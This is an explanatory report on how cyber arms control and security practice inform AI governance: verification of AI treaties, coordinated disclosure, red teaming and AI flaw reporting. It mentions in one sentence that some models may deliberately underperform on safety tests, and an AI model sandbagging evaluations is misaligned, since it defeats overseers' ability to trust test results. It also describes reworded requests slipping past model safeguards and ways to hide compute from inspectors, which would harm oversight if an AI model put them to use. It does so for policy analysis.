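2. Governments cannot verify limits on each other's software.
3. Governments will not accept serious limits on a valuable technology unless they can verify that their rivals are keeping them too.

If all three are true, governments will not accept serious limits on AI.

The third premise has exceptions. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions do not require formal inspections. But they find that arms control works best for weapons of little military value, and many armed forces expect AI to transform warfare. The first two premises are therefore more open to dispute.

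Lamberth and Scharre give two reasons to believe that limits on AI weapons would be hard to verify. A "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one, so an observer cannot tell from outside what its software does. If a permitted weapon differs from a banned one only in its code, the owner can change the code as soon as the inspectors leave.

Only some of the people who applied this reasoning to AI took it from cyber arms control. Reinhold and Reuter (2022), of the Technical University of Darmstadt, provide a documented link between the fields. They studied how AI would affect cyber weapons and called the two technologies "natural siblings" from a technical standpoint.

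Other research approached AI agreements through weapons control rather than cyberspace. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) took the problem from work on banning autonomous weapons. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) drew on the history of attempts to ban or regulate weapons and concluded that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that governments might control particular uses. The pessimism about verifying AI agreements therefore comes partly from research on cyberspace and is partly a separate response to the same properties of software.

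### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Inspections can fail even when inspectors know what to look for. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments often refuse to let inspectors in because they learn too much. Someone who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. The paper uses this to explain why rivals rarely agree to avoid an arms race, even though arms races are expensive and both should gain from an agreement. The usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete because a government could remove that fear by accepting inspections.

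They express this as a model in which one state might arm and the other monitors it. An agreement has to meet two conditions. First, cheating must not pay. If the states value the next period almost as much as the present one, the condition is roughly:

(p + d(1 − p)) × R ≥ pG − c

Here p is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. R is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, G is the gain from getting the weapon instead of being punished, and c is the cost of the programme.

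Suppose a secret weapons programme has a 0.2 chance of success (p), brings a gain of 90 if it succeeds (G) and costs 2 (c), while the reward for keeping the agreement is 20 (R). Cheating then brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 90 − 2, or 16. The cheater loses the reward if the programme succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if the other state detects it first. The expected loss reaches 16 only if the chance of detection (d) is at least 0.75. If spies and satellites would catch just 40 per cent of such programmes, the agreement also needs inspections.

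The second condition is that inspections must not give the inspecting state so large a military advantage that it could do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it had learned. If the only inspections that raise detection to 75 per cent also reveal how to defeat the other side, no agreement can meet both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared that France would discover how weak they were. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States and the Soviet Union solved the problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators gave up their demand to inspect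 any site at any time and proposed a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile as it left, without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The same trade-off would affect AI. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues give the example of an agreement that lets inspectors find every chip at its declared location. An army that depended on those chips would not want a rival to know where they were. An article in War on the Rocks adds that better AI tools for analysing inspection data would detect more violations but also extract more secrets.

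### Why AI might belong with cyber weapons

Vaynman developed this theory further with a colleague, Tristan Volpe. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two features of a technology determine how severe the trade-off is. One is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses. The other is how widely armies and businesses use the technology, since inspectors of a common technology see many things the agreement does not cover. They assessed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves:

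| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships: treaties that rivals checked through intelligence |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination a "dead zone". American and Soviet negotiators encountered it in talks that began in 1978 on banning anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find an acceptable way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

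Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons in the dead zone and expect AI to fall there too. They argue that military AI will probably look like civilian AI unless inspectors can read the code, and that governments will refuse to show them code that their armies and companies use for many other purposes. This is the clearest published case for treating AI as another cyber weapon. It is strongest for AI inside military systems and weaker for the training of large models, where an observer can start by examining the hardware.

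### Inspecting part of a weapon

Some of the software problem may be solvable too. Mittelsteadt accepts that fully inspecting a military drone is unrealistic, because its code is complex and secret and its use of AI isn't visible. But an inspector who wants to know whether a human decides when the drone fires doesn't need to examine unrelated systems, such as the fuel system.

Mittelsteadt therefore divides the drone into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. The firing system would be in a verification zone, so the inspector could trace where its commands come from. If they come from a human operator through parts the inspector can examine, AI does not control the decision to fire. If they come from a quarantine zone, the inspector has to assume that AI might control it.

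Inspectors could record the code's cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the code, to check later that nobody has changed it. The same code always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a very different one. Because nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the code, a later inspection can reveal a change without exposing the software. Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor trained to recognise the electromagnetic radiation a drone's computers normally give off and to report unfamiliar patterns. In one study, a similar method detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time.

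Existing weapons would need substantial redesign before these checks could work. A matching hash also shows only that the code an inspector checked hasn't changed, so a second computer hidden elsewhere in the drone could defeat the system. Governments would have to accept these drawbacks for weapons they might want to update during a war.

### Chips and electricity

The main reply to the pessimists attacks the first premise. AI is software, but developers cannot train a leading model without physical equipment. Suppose a treaty requires governments to declare every training run that uses at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The run then needs:

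10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

Finishing in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, takes about 32,000 chips. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 45 megawatts, roughly the average use of more than 35,000 American homes, whereas malware fits on a memory stick.

The chips are also easier to trace than code because few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Lamberth and Scharre describe how the United States used this concentration in 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. But the restrictions gave companies a reason to find suppliers outside American control, and China is building its own industry. More separate supply chains make it harder for any one government to know how many chips exist.

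Counting chips also requires great accuracy. If factories have made a million chips of this kind and inspectors account for 98 per cent of them, the 20,000 missing chips could complete the same training run in about 145 days. Harack and colleagues still think counting helps, because every chip that inspectors account for reduces how much computing a government can do in secret.

Inspectors need to find a data centre and also know what its chips are doing. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same from outside either way.

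### Two studies of how verification could work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into two parts. Inspectors must check that a government's declared computing follows the rules, and that it has no undeclared computing large enough to matter. The study draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and covers the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. It proposes six ways to check compliance:

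| Method | How it works | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run for confidential analysis | Some features exist, but serious security problems remain and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters estimate how much computing took place, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
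| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to use, but effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Has precedents, but effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Already in use, but effectiveness unclear |

If a developer declares work that would keep its data centre 60 per cent busy, but power meters show it running close to full capacity, inspectors would ask what the rest of the capacity was used for. A dishonest developer could deliberately make its declared work wasteful to account for the gap, so inspectors also need to estimate how much power that work would use if done efficiently. Baker and colleagues list making this estimate among the unsolved problems.

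Baker and colleagues conclude that each of the six methods could eventually provide meaningful evidence, and that together they would compensate for one another's weaknesses. For now, a determined government could probably evade the methods that use chips, taps and sensors. The methods that use people could start sooner, but they depend on staff being willing and able to report what they know. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose secrets or concentrate power in whoever runs it.

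Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford University, set themselves a harder problem. They assumed that:

- developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency;
- better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can achieve;
- armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work;
- a treaty may have to cover even that secret work.

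They judged how well governments could verify several kinds of agreement, both at the time of writing and after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | At the time of writing | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
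| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Their plan for data centres tries to avoid the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described:

1. While a developer trains a model, trusted hardware produces cryptographic commitments. Like Mittelsteadt's hashes, these short strings fix what the code, data and model were without revealing them.
2. The developer later sends the files in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both governments have built and guard together.
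3. Computers there check that the files match the commitments, then run tests on them. The inspecting government can keep its tests secret too.
4. Only the results leave the building.

The commitments could come from security features that some leading chips already have, or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install some of these devices within months, because they do not need the most advanced manufacturing. New features inside AI chips would take several years to spread, and inspectors cannot check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that many questions remain about the cost and difficulty of installing network devices on a large scale.

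Like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, the neutral data centre reveals one fact and hides the rest. It also resembles the third-party monitor that Coe and Vaynman suggested as a way out of the dilemma they described, in an article that Harack and colleagues cite. Coe and Vaynman warned, however, that a monitor helps only if both sides trust it to report cheating and to keep its data safe from spies. A building that held both countries' most advanced models would be an extremely attractive target for spies.

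The two studies support each other less than their similar conclusions suggest, because they share an author, Miles Brundage. Both also describe systems that engineers have yet to build or test fully. They do show that the cyber argument does not rule out verifying AI agreements. Harack and colleagues accept that robust agreements on creating cyber weapons are infeasible, but they do not think the same is true of agreements on computing in data centres.

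### Cheaper training and scattered chips

Dangerous models may come to need fewer chips. Lamberth and Scharre cite research finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, the training run of 10^26 operations would need a sixteenth as much compute after three years, or about 2,000 chips and 2.8 megawatts. After six years it would need about 125 chips. Other kinds of AI may improve at a different rate, but any steady improvement would keep reducing the number of chips needed.

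How much better algorithms weaken a treaty depends on its purpose. If governments want to slow down the most advanced models, a limit on large training runs can remain useful, because developers can combine better algorithms with more chips. If governments want to stop a particular ability from spreading, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, they have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. Eventually it would cover the computers of ordinary companies and universities.

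A government could also hide a large training run by slowing it down or splitting it up. The original run would need only about 7,900 chips if it took a year instead of 90 days. If the 32,000 chips were divided among 100 sites, each site would hold 320 chips and draw about 450 kilowatts, which a satellite probably couldn't distinguish from ordinary office computing. Inspectors would then have to rely on tracing chips and on informants. Harack and colleagues note that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty might also have to control gaming chips or limit what they can do.

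Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem with hidden sites. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), an early international inspection system concentrated on facilities that governments declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. All the weapons programmes involved were discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. There might be less time to discover secret AI training, since a run can finish in months.

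### After the training is over

Training is the best time to detect a forbidden model because running a finished model takes much less compute. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Someone who steals it doesn't have to pay for training or operate the 45-megawatt site that might have attracted attention. Lamberth and Scharre cite Meta's LLaMA model, which leaked on the online forum 4chan. A developer can also release a model deliberately, as several Chinese companies now do.

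A finished model therefore resembles malware in the ways that matter most to an inspector, because a government can copy it, hide it and falsely claim to have deleted it. Unlike malware, a model still works after someone has examined it, so the main danger of inspection is theft. The neutral data centre addresses that danger, but it could not protect the usefulness of malware, which is lost once a test reveals the flaw it exploits.

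Large-scale use of AI is easier to observe than small-scale use because serving millions of customers, or running a million AI agents at once, takes many chips. Baker and colleagues include such use in their study. Governments could plausibly check that a developer tests a model before releasing it widely, but they could not plausibly check that an intelligence agency never runs even one copy.

A model that passes the tests might still be unsafe. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. Inspectors could confirm that a model scored below a limit on a test of biological knowledge even if the test didn't cover the knowledge a terrorist would need. Some models may also deliberately underperform on tests, which Harack and colleagues list as an open problem.

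### Limits on what AI may do

Rules on military use of AI most resemble limits on cyber weapons, but governments can sometimes choose rules that can be checked without inspecting software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest, for example, regulating objects that other countries can see. If governments fear swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, including those without AI. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly banned whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. Such a ban is easier to check, but armies also lose weapons that raised no concern.

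The other way is to regulate visible behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed ship may come to another vessel. Vaynman and Volpe also recommend rules on behaviour for technologies in the dead zone, although other countries can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. A software update could change an uncrewed ship's behaviour at any time, so past good conduct would be weak evidence of how it would act in a crisis.

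Neither method works for decisions inside a command system. Other governments cannot see whether a human or an AI recommended a nuclear strike, or whether the human who approved it had time to think.

The comparison with cyber weapons therefore fits some rules much better than others:

| Rule | What other governments could check | Does it resemble a limit on cyber weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on very large training runs | Chips, buildings and electricity, and perhaps the computing itself | No, while training needs thousands of chips |
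| Tests before large-scale release | Declared models, if the proposed hardware works | Partly |
| Ban on keeping a particular trained model | Very little, because the model is a file | Yes |
| Ban on all small armed drones | The drones | No |
| Rules on how uncrewed ships behave near others | The ships' movements | Only as much as a ban on certain cyberattacks does |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Almost nothing | Yes |

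Even a rule that governments can check needs a procedure for deciding who has broken it. The rules governments have accepted so far are also not the easiest to verify. The United States and China have both endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, which neither can verify, but they have not agreed to limit the training of large models. Ease of verification therefore cannot fully explain which rules they accept. Harack and colleagues expect most AI computing to remain unverifiable without political will.

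## Computer security practice as a model for preventing AI misuse

AI developers can adopt practices from computer security without waiting for governments to agree on a treaty. Red teaming and restricted access to dangerous models are now established, though the meaning of "red teaming" has changed. Companies have been much slower to share reports of flaws in AI models. The practices work best when somebody can repair the flaw, and many harms from AI can't be fixed with anything like a software patch.

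### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure has five main steps:

1. A finder discovers a flaw in a program and checks that it is real.
2. The finder privately tells the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the program.
3. The two agree on a deadline, or the finder sets one.
4. The vendor writes a patch and sends it to users.
5. The finder publishes the details, so that other engineers can learn from the mistake.

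The usual deadline for publishing a software flaw is 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the vendor finishes early, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's search for such flaws. If the vendor releases a patch on day 20, the finder publishes around day 65. If the vendor does nothing, the finder publishes on day 90.

The threat of publication gives vendors a reason to fix flaws quickly, but a rigid deadline can expose users. In January 2015, Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to patch it. Tech Brew mentions the companies' dispute over this in its coverage of flaws found by AI.

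Many vendors run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Red teams may be an organisation's own staff or hired experts, and a "blue team" may try to stop them.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in an old dispute over whether to publish security flaws. Supporters of secrecy argue that publishing a flaw tells criminals how to exploit it. Supporters of openness reply that criminals will find it anyway, and that vendors ignore private reports unless they fear embarrassment. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that the answer depends on the field. Publishing a program's code lets many programmers look for flaws and fix them, but an army that publishes a map of its land mines learns almost nothing in return.

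Other trades have different habits about publishing security flaws. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. Locksmiths called this irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) proposed bringing computer security practices into AI. The report grew out of "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge professor of security engineering, attended alongside AI researchers such as Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and practical.

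*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had 26 authors, who came from both computer security and AI. Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson worked for Endgame, a computer security company, and Peter Eckersley worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Others worked at OpenAI or studied AI governance at Oxford and Cambridge.

The third of the report's four recommendations was to identify best practices in fields with more experience of dual-use problems, "such as computer security", and import them where they applied. This is unusually clear evidence of borrowing. The report called red teaming clearly valuable for AI, but mostly asked questions about the other practices on its list:

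| Practice | Use in computer security | Proposal or question for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Staged attacks reveal weaknesses | Developers should use it extensively, especially for critical systems |
| Formal verification | A mathematical proof shows that a program meets its specification | Can anyone prove important properties of an AI system? |
| Responsible disclosure (an older name for coordinated disclosure) | Finders report flaws privately first | Does AI need its own confidential procedures? |
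| Forecasting | Analysts track how often people find and exploit flaws | Could forecasts of AI-enabled attacks give defenders time to prepare? |
| Security tools | Software tests for common flaws automatically | Which tests should become standard for AI? |
| Secure hardware | Chips resist tampering | Could chips prevent people from copying a model, or record its use? |

An appendix added bug bounties for flaws specific to AI. The report also considered reviewing risky research before publication, sharing some of it only with trusted organisations, and "central access", in which customers use a model over the internet without receiving a copy. The provider can then limit how fast they use it and cut off those who misuse it. Some workshop participants thought concentrating power in such providers was the biggest threat from AI. The report also warned companies not to use the danger of misuse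 as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

Central access is now the normal way to sell leading models, although companies had commercial reasons to choose it anyway. Formal verification has transferred least from computer security to AI. Many people at the workshop doubted that it could work for such complex systems, and it is hard to specify what a model should do in every situation. Nobody has proved that a leading model will refuse every request for help with an attack. Secure hardware is more developed, but Baker and colleagues found serious security problems in the features that chips already have.

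### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible English text. It released a small version but held back the larger ones because people might use them to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. OpenAI called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the announcement, had also worked on the 2018 report, which is further evidence that OpenAI drew on security practice.

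The term had changed meaning, however. Someone who finds a software flaw delays publishing it so that the vendor can write a patch, but no patch could stop people from believing a fake article. OpenAI's delay instead gave researchers time to study possible misuse and ways to detect generated text.

OpenAI's critics also used arguments from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news, and published the code. They argued that malicious users could easily build their own version and that defenders needed a model to study. Two master's students at Brown University recreated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected in an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software vulnerabilities often wait only about a month before publishing them, while OpenAI had waited several months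 to release its model.

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This does not settle the argument, because the model may never have been very dangerous.

### How red teaming changed

In April 2020 Brundage, Avin and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which recommended red teaming, bounties for finding safety and bias problems, and sharing information about AI incidents. The 2018 report had proposed such practices mainly to prevent attacks, and the 2020 report added the aim of helping outsiders check developers' claims about their own systems.

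Red teaming is the computer security practice that has spread furthest among AI developers. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and other leading developers adopted similar tests. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already available to the public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated abuse tests.

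In computer security, a red team attacks a whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, usually with a clear goal such as reaching a customer database. An AI red team often just sends requests to a model to see whether it gives harmful answers, so the result depends on what the testers consider harmful. Blocking one successful request may not stop a reworded version. The 2018 report asked whether AI systems could be attacked in too many ways for red teams to find most of the serious flaws. That possibility is still a good reason not to treat a test that finds no flaws as proof of safety.

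### Reporting flaws in AI models

A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards may not know whom to tell. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed three remedies that drew on software security. Researchers would use a standard report form, developers would protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared system would pass each report to every affected company.

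In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Google's bounty programme covered three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines, and sent complaints about harmful content elsewhere. They found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, although the same attack can work on several companies' models.

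Software security has coordination centres that can alert every affected vendor, and a common catalogue of known flaws. Many AI researchers did not know that these centres existed or that some accept reports about AI. Longpre and colleagues conclude that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" its software equivalent.

The paper's tool, FLARE-AI, has six compulsory questions and can send one report to many developers, databases and coordination centres. Staff from the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates software disclosures, co-wrote the paper. The paper does not yet show that the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

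A shared form also leaves open what counts as a flaw. Most engineers would agree that a program that lets a stranger read its users' passwords has a flaw, but people may disagree about whether a model's answer to a chemistry question is dangerous or educational. Longpre and colleagues accept that any definition of a flaw involves such judgements.

Bug bounties have transferred to AI more easily, because a company can run one alone. They also let the company set the terms. Anthropic, for example, supports researchers' right to publish what they find, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it has given written confirmation. This gives the company more control than it would have if the researcher set a deadline for publication.

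### Harms that nobody can patch

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed both vocabulary and conclusions from computer security without checking that the conclusions held for AI. Dafoe had co-written the 2018 report. The two considered whether publishing a piece of research would help attackers or defenders more.

Publishing a discovery helps attackers less if they would have made it themselves or if they lack the skill to use it. Attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" gain the most, because they can use the discovery but could not have made it. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every group could use it, and they suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

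Defenders gain from publication if they did not already know about the problem and if it prompts more people to work on it. They also need a solution that works and that they can spread cheaply. Software usually meets these conditions, but other fields may not:

| What someone publishes | Can defenders fix the problem? | How does the fix spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a web browser | Yes, often within weeks | Automatic updates |
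| A way to copy master keys | Yes, by replacing the lock system | One building at a time |
| A way to make a dangerous virus | Perhaps not; HIV still has no vaccine | Through vaccination, if a vaccine exists |
| A way to imitate voices | Only partly | People change how they recognise one another |

Criminals have already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is useful in ordinary life and hard to give up. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. Attackers can also train their models to evade detectors. When the Grover team filtered out the fake articles that its detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch.

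Large platforms may also gain less from publication than its supporters assume, because companies such as Facebook employ enough AI researchers to make many of the relevant discoveries themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. They left out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so they did not conclude that researchers should publish less overall. Brundage and colleagues had anticipated part of this difference in 2018, when they expected people to be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking.

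The objection applies most strongly to models that anyone can download, because nobody can update the copies that other people already have. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, so a private report about a weak safeguard can lead to a quick, if incomplete, repair.

### Project Glasswing

AI models now also find flaws in ordinary software, where coordinated disclosure should work best. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It did not release the model to the public, but gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, describes this as a way to help defenders before similar models spread.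 By June Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The 2018 report had suggested almost the same arrangement: trusted organisations could share AI research that helped them find software flaws but would be harmful if it spread widely. Amodei, who co-wrote the report, now runs Anthropic, so it may plausibly have influenced the announcement, but the announcement does not cite it.

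OpenAI similarly limited the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals. These restrictions are closer to the original purpose of disclosure than GPT-2's staged release was, because defenders can use the delay to write patches.

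Anthropic follows a version of the 90-day convention when it reports flaws it finds in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and volunteers often maintain. Its experience with the Firefox browser shows how AI changes the first two steps. Anthropic says that by the time three researchers had checked one flaw and reported it with a proposed patch, its Claude model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, asked Anthropic to send all its findings at once without checking each one.

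Finding flaws has since become much faster than fixing them. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the figures for May, and Anthropic gives those for November:

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

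Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. The share of flaws with patches doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. The figures overstate the problem somewhat, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and many of the reports were recent.

A disclosure deadline is supposed to pressure vendors that could act faster, but it does little good when the vendor is an overworked volunteer. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so a maintainer who handled them one at a time would fix about six in 90 days. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Delaying publication keeps unpatched flaws secret but leaves them open to anyone else who finds them, while publishing on time reveals them to attackers. About three weeks after Anthropic launched its public list, the security company VulnCheck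 noticed ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without being published. The list now includes details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended.

Secrecy also makes the programme hard to judge. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic has in effect replied that releasing details before patches are widespread would endanger users. The company did publish cryptographic hashes of some unpatched findings, so it can later prove what it knew without revealing it now. It has also loosened its partners' confidentiality terms. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for this.

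Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted software, which engineers can patch quickly, with society, which they cannot. Glasswing's backlog shows that patching software can also be too slow when a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, are harder to repair than flaws in a program. Anthropic has handled them differently depending on whether anyone used the affected method. In July 2026 it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected a system in use.

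The cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed public work of this kind in a comment on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). The world is replacing older algorithms with "post-quantum" ones, which should withstand future quantum computers, so this is a good time to find out which of the new ones are weak.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Their procedure kept the private first report of coordinated disclosure but changed most of the rest:

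| Step | Ordinary software flaw | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| First report | To the vendor | To the US government |
| Repair | The vendor patches the program | Organisations everywhere switch to different algorithms |
| Deadline for publishing details | Usually 90 days | None announced |
| Publication | Details, once users have had time to update | Only the existence of the weaknesses so far |

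Shevlane and Dafoe's framework gives some support to this caution. A solution exists in the post-quantum standards, but organisations are slow to adopt it. In June an American executive order gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching to these standards, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a warning from the National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later. Switching to the new standards will not protect data they have already copied.

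The same framework suggests that secrecy may not last. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third developer or a foreign government could too. Keeping the methods secret can still help, but only if organisations use the time to switch.

The first warnings, three days before the joint statement, caused confusion. The US government announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries about cryptography in current use, but did not name the algorithms. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe mixed messages that even security experts struggled to interpret, while the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. The coordinated statements of 5 December were partly meant to calm people.

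The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian criticised the secrecy in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the day before the joint statement. He wrote that, as he understood it, the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy, which left everyone else to guess from hints. He feared that panic would lead organisations to rush the change and break important systems.

He also asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses. Unlike an ordinary vendor, which wants to fix its product, an intelligence agency can gain from leaving a flaw open, as the NSA did with the Windows flaw behind WannaCry. The United States has a process for deciding whether to reveal flaws its agencies discover. Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. There is no public evidence that the NSA knew beforehand, and in this case it urged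 organisations to switch faster.

Those organisations can replace an algorithm without knowing how an attack works, but they need to know which systems to replace first. In its guidance, the NSA lists encryption methods to remove from the government's most sensitive networks but does not say whether anyone has weakened them. A hospital or a small bank therefore has to plan an expensive change without knowing which of its systems are most at risk.

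## The people, funders and institutions that moved from cyber policy to AI

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) had several authors from computer security, which is one way that field's practices reached AI developers. Scholars of cyber policy also moved into AI, many of whom worked at centres that one American donor, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, had paid to create or expand. These moves are easy to document, but it is harder to show that they changed how anyone governs AI.

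### The Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative

In March 2014 the Hewlett Foundation's board approved a Cyber Initiative with a budget of $20 million over five years. The foundation's president, Larry Kramer, wrote in a foundation post that governments and companies were spending vast sums on stopping hackers, while hardly anyone was studying the long-term consequences. Few people had the right training, and those who did seldom spoke to each other.

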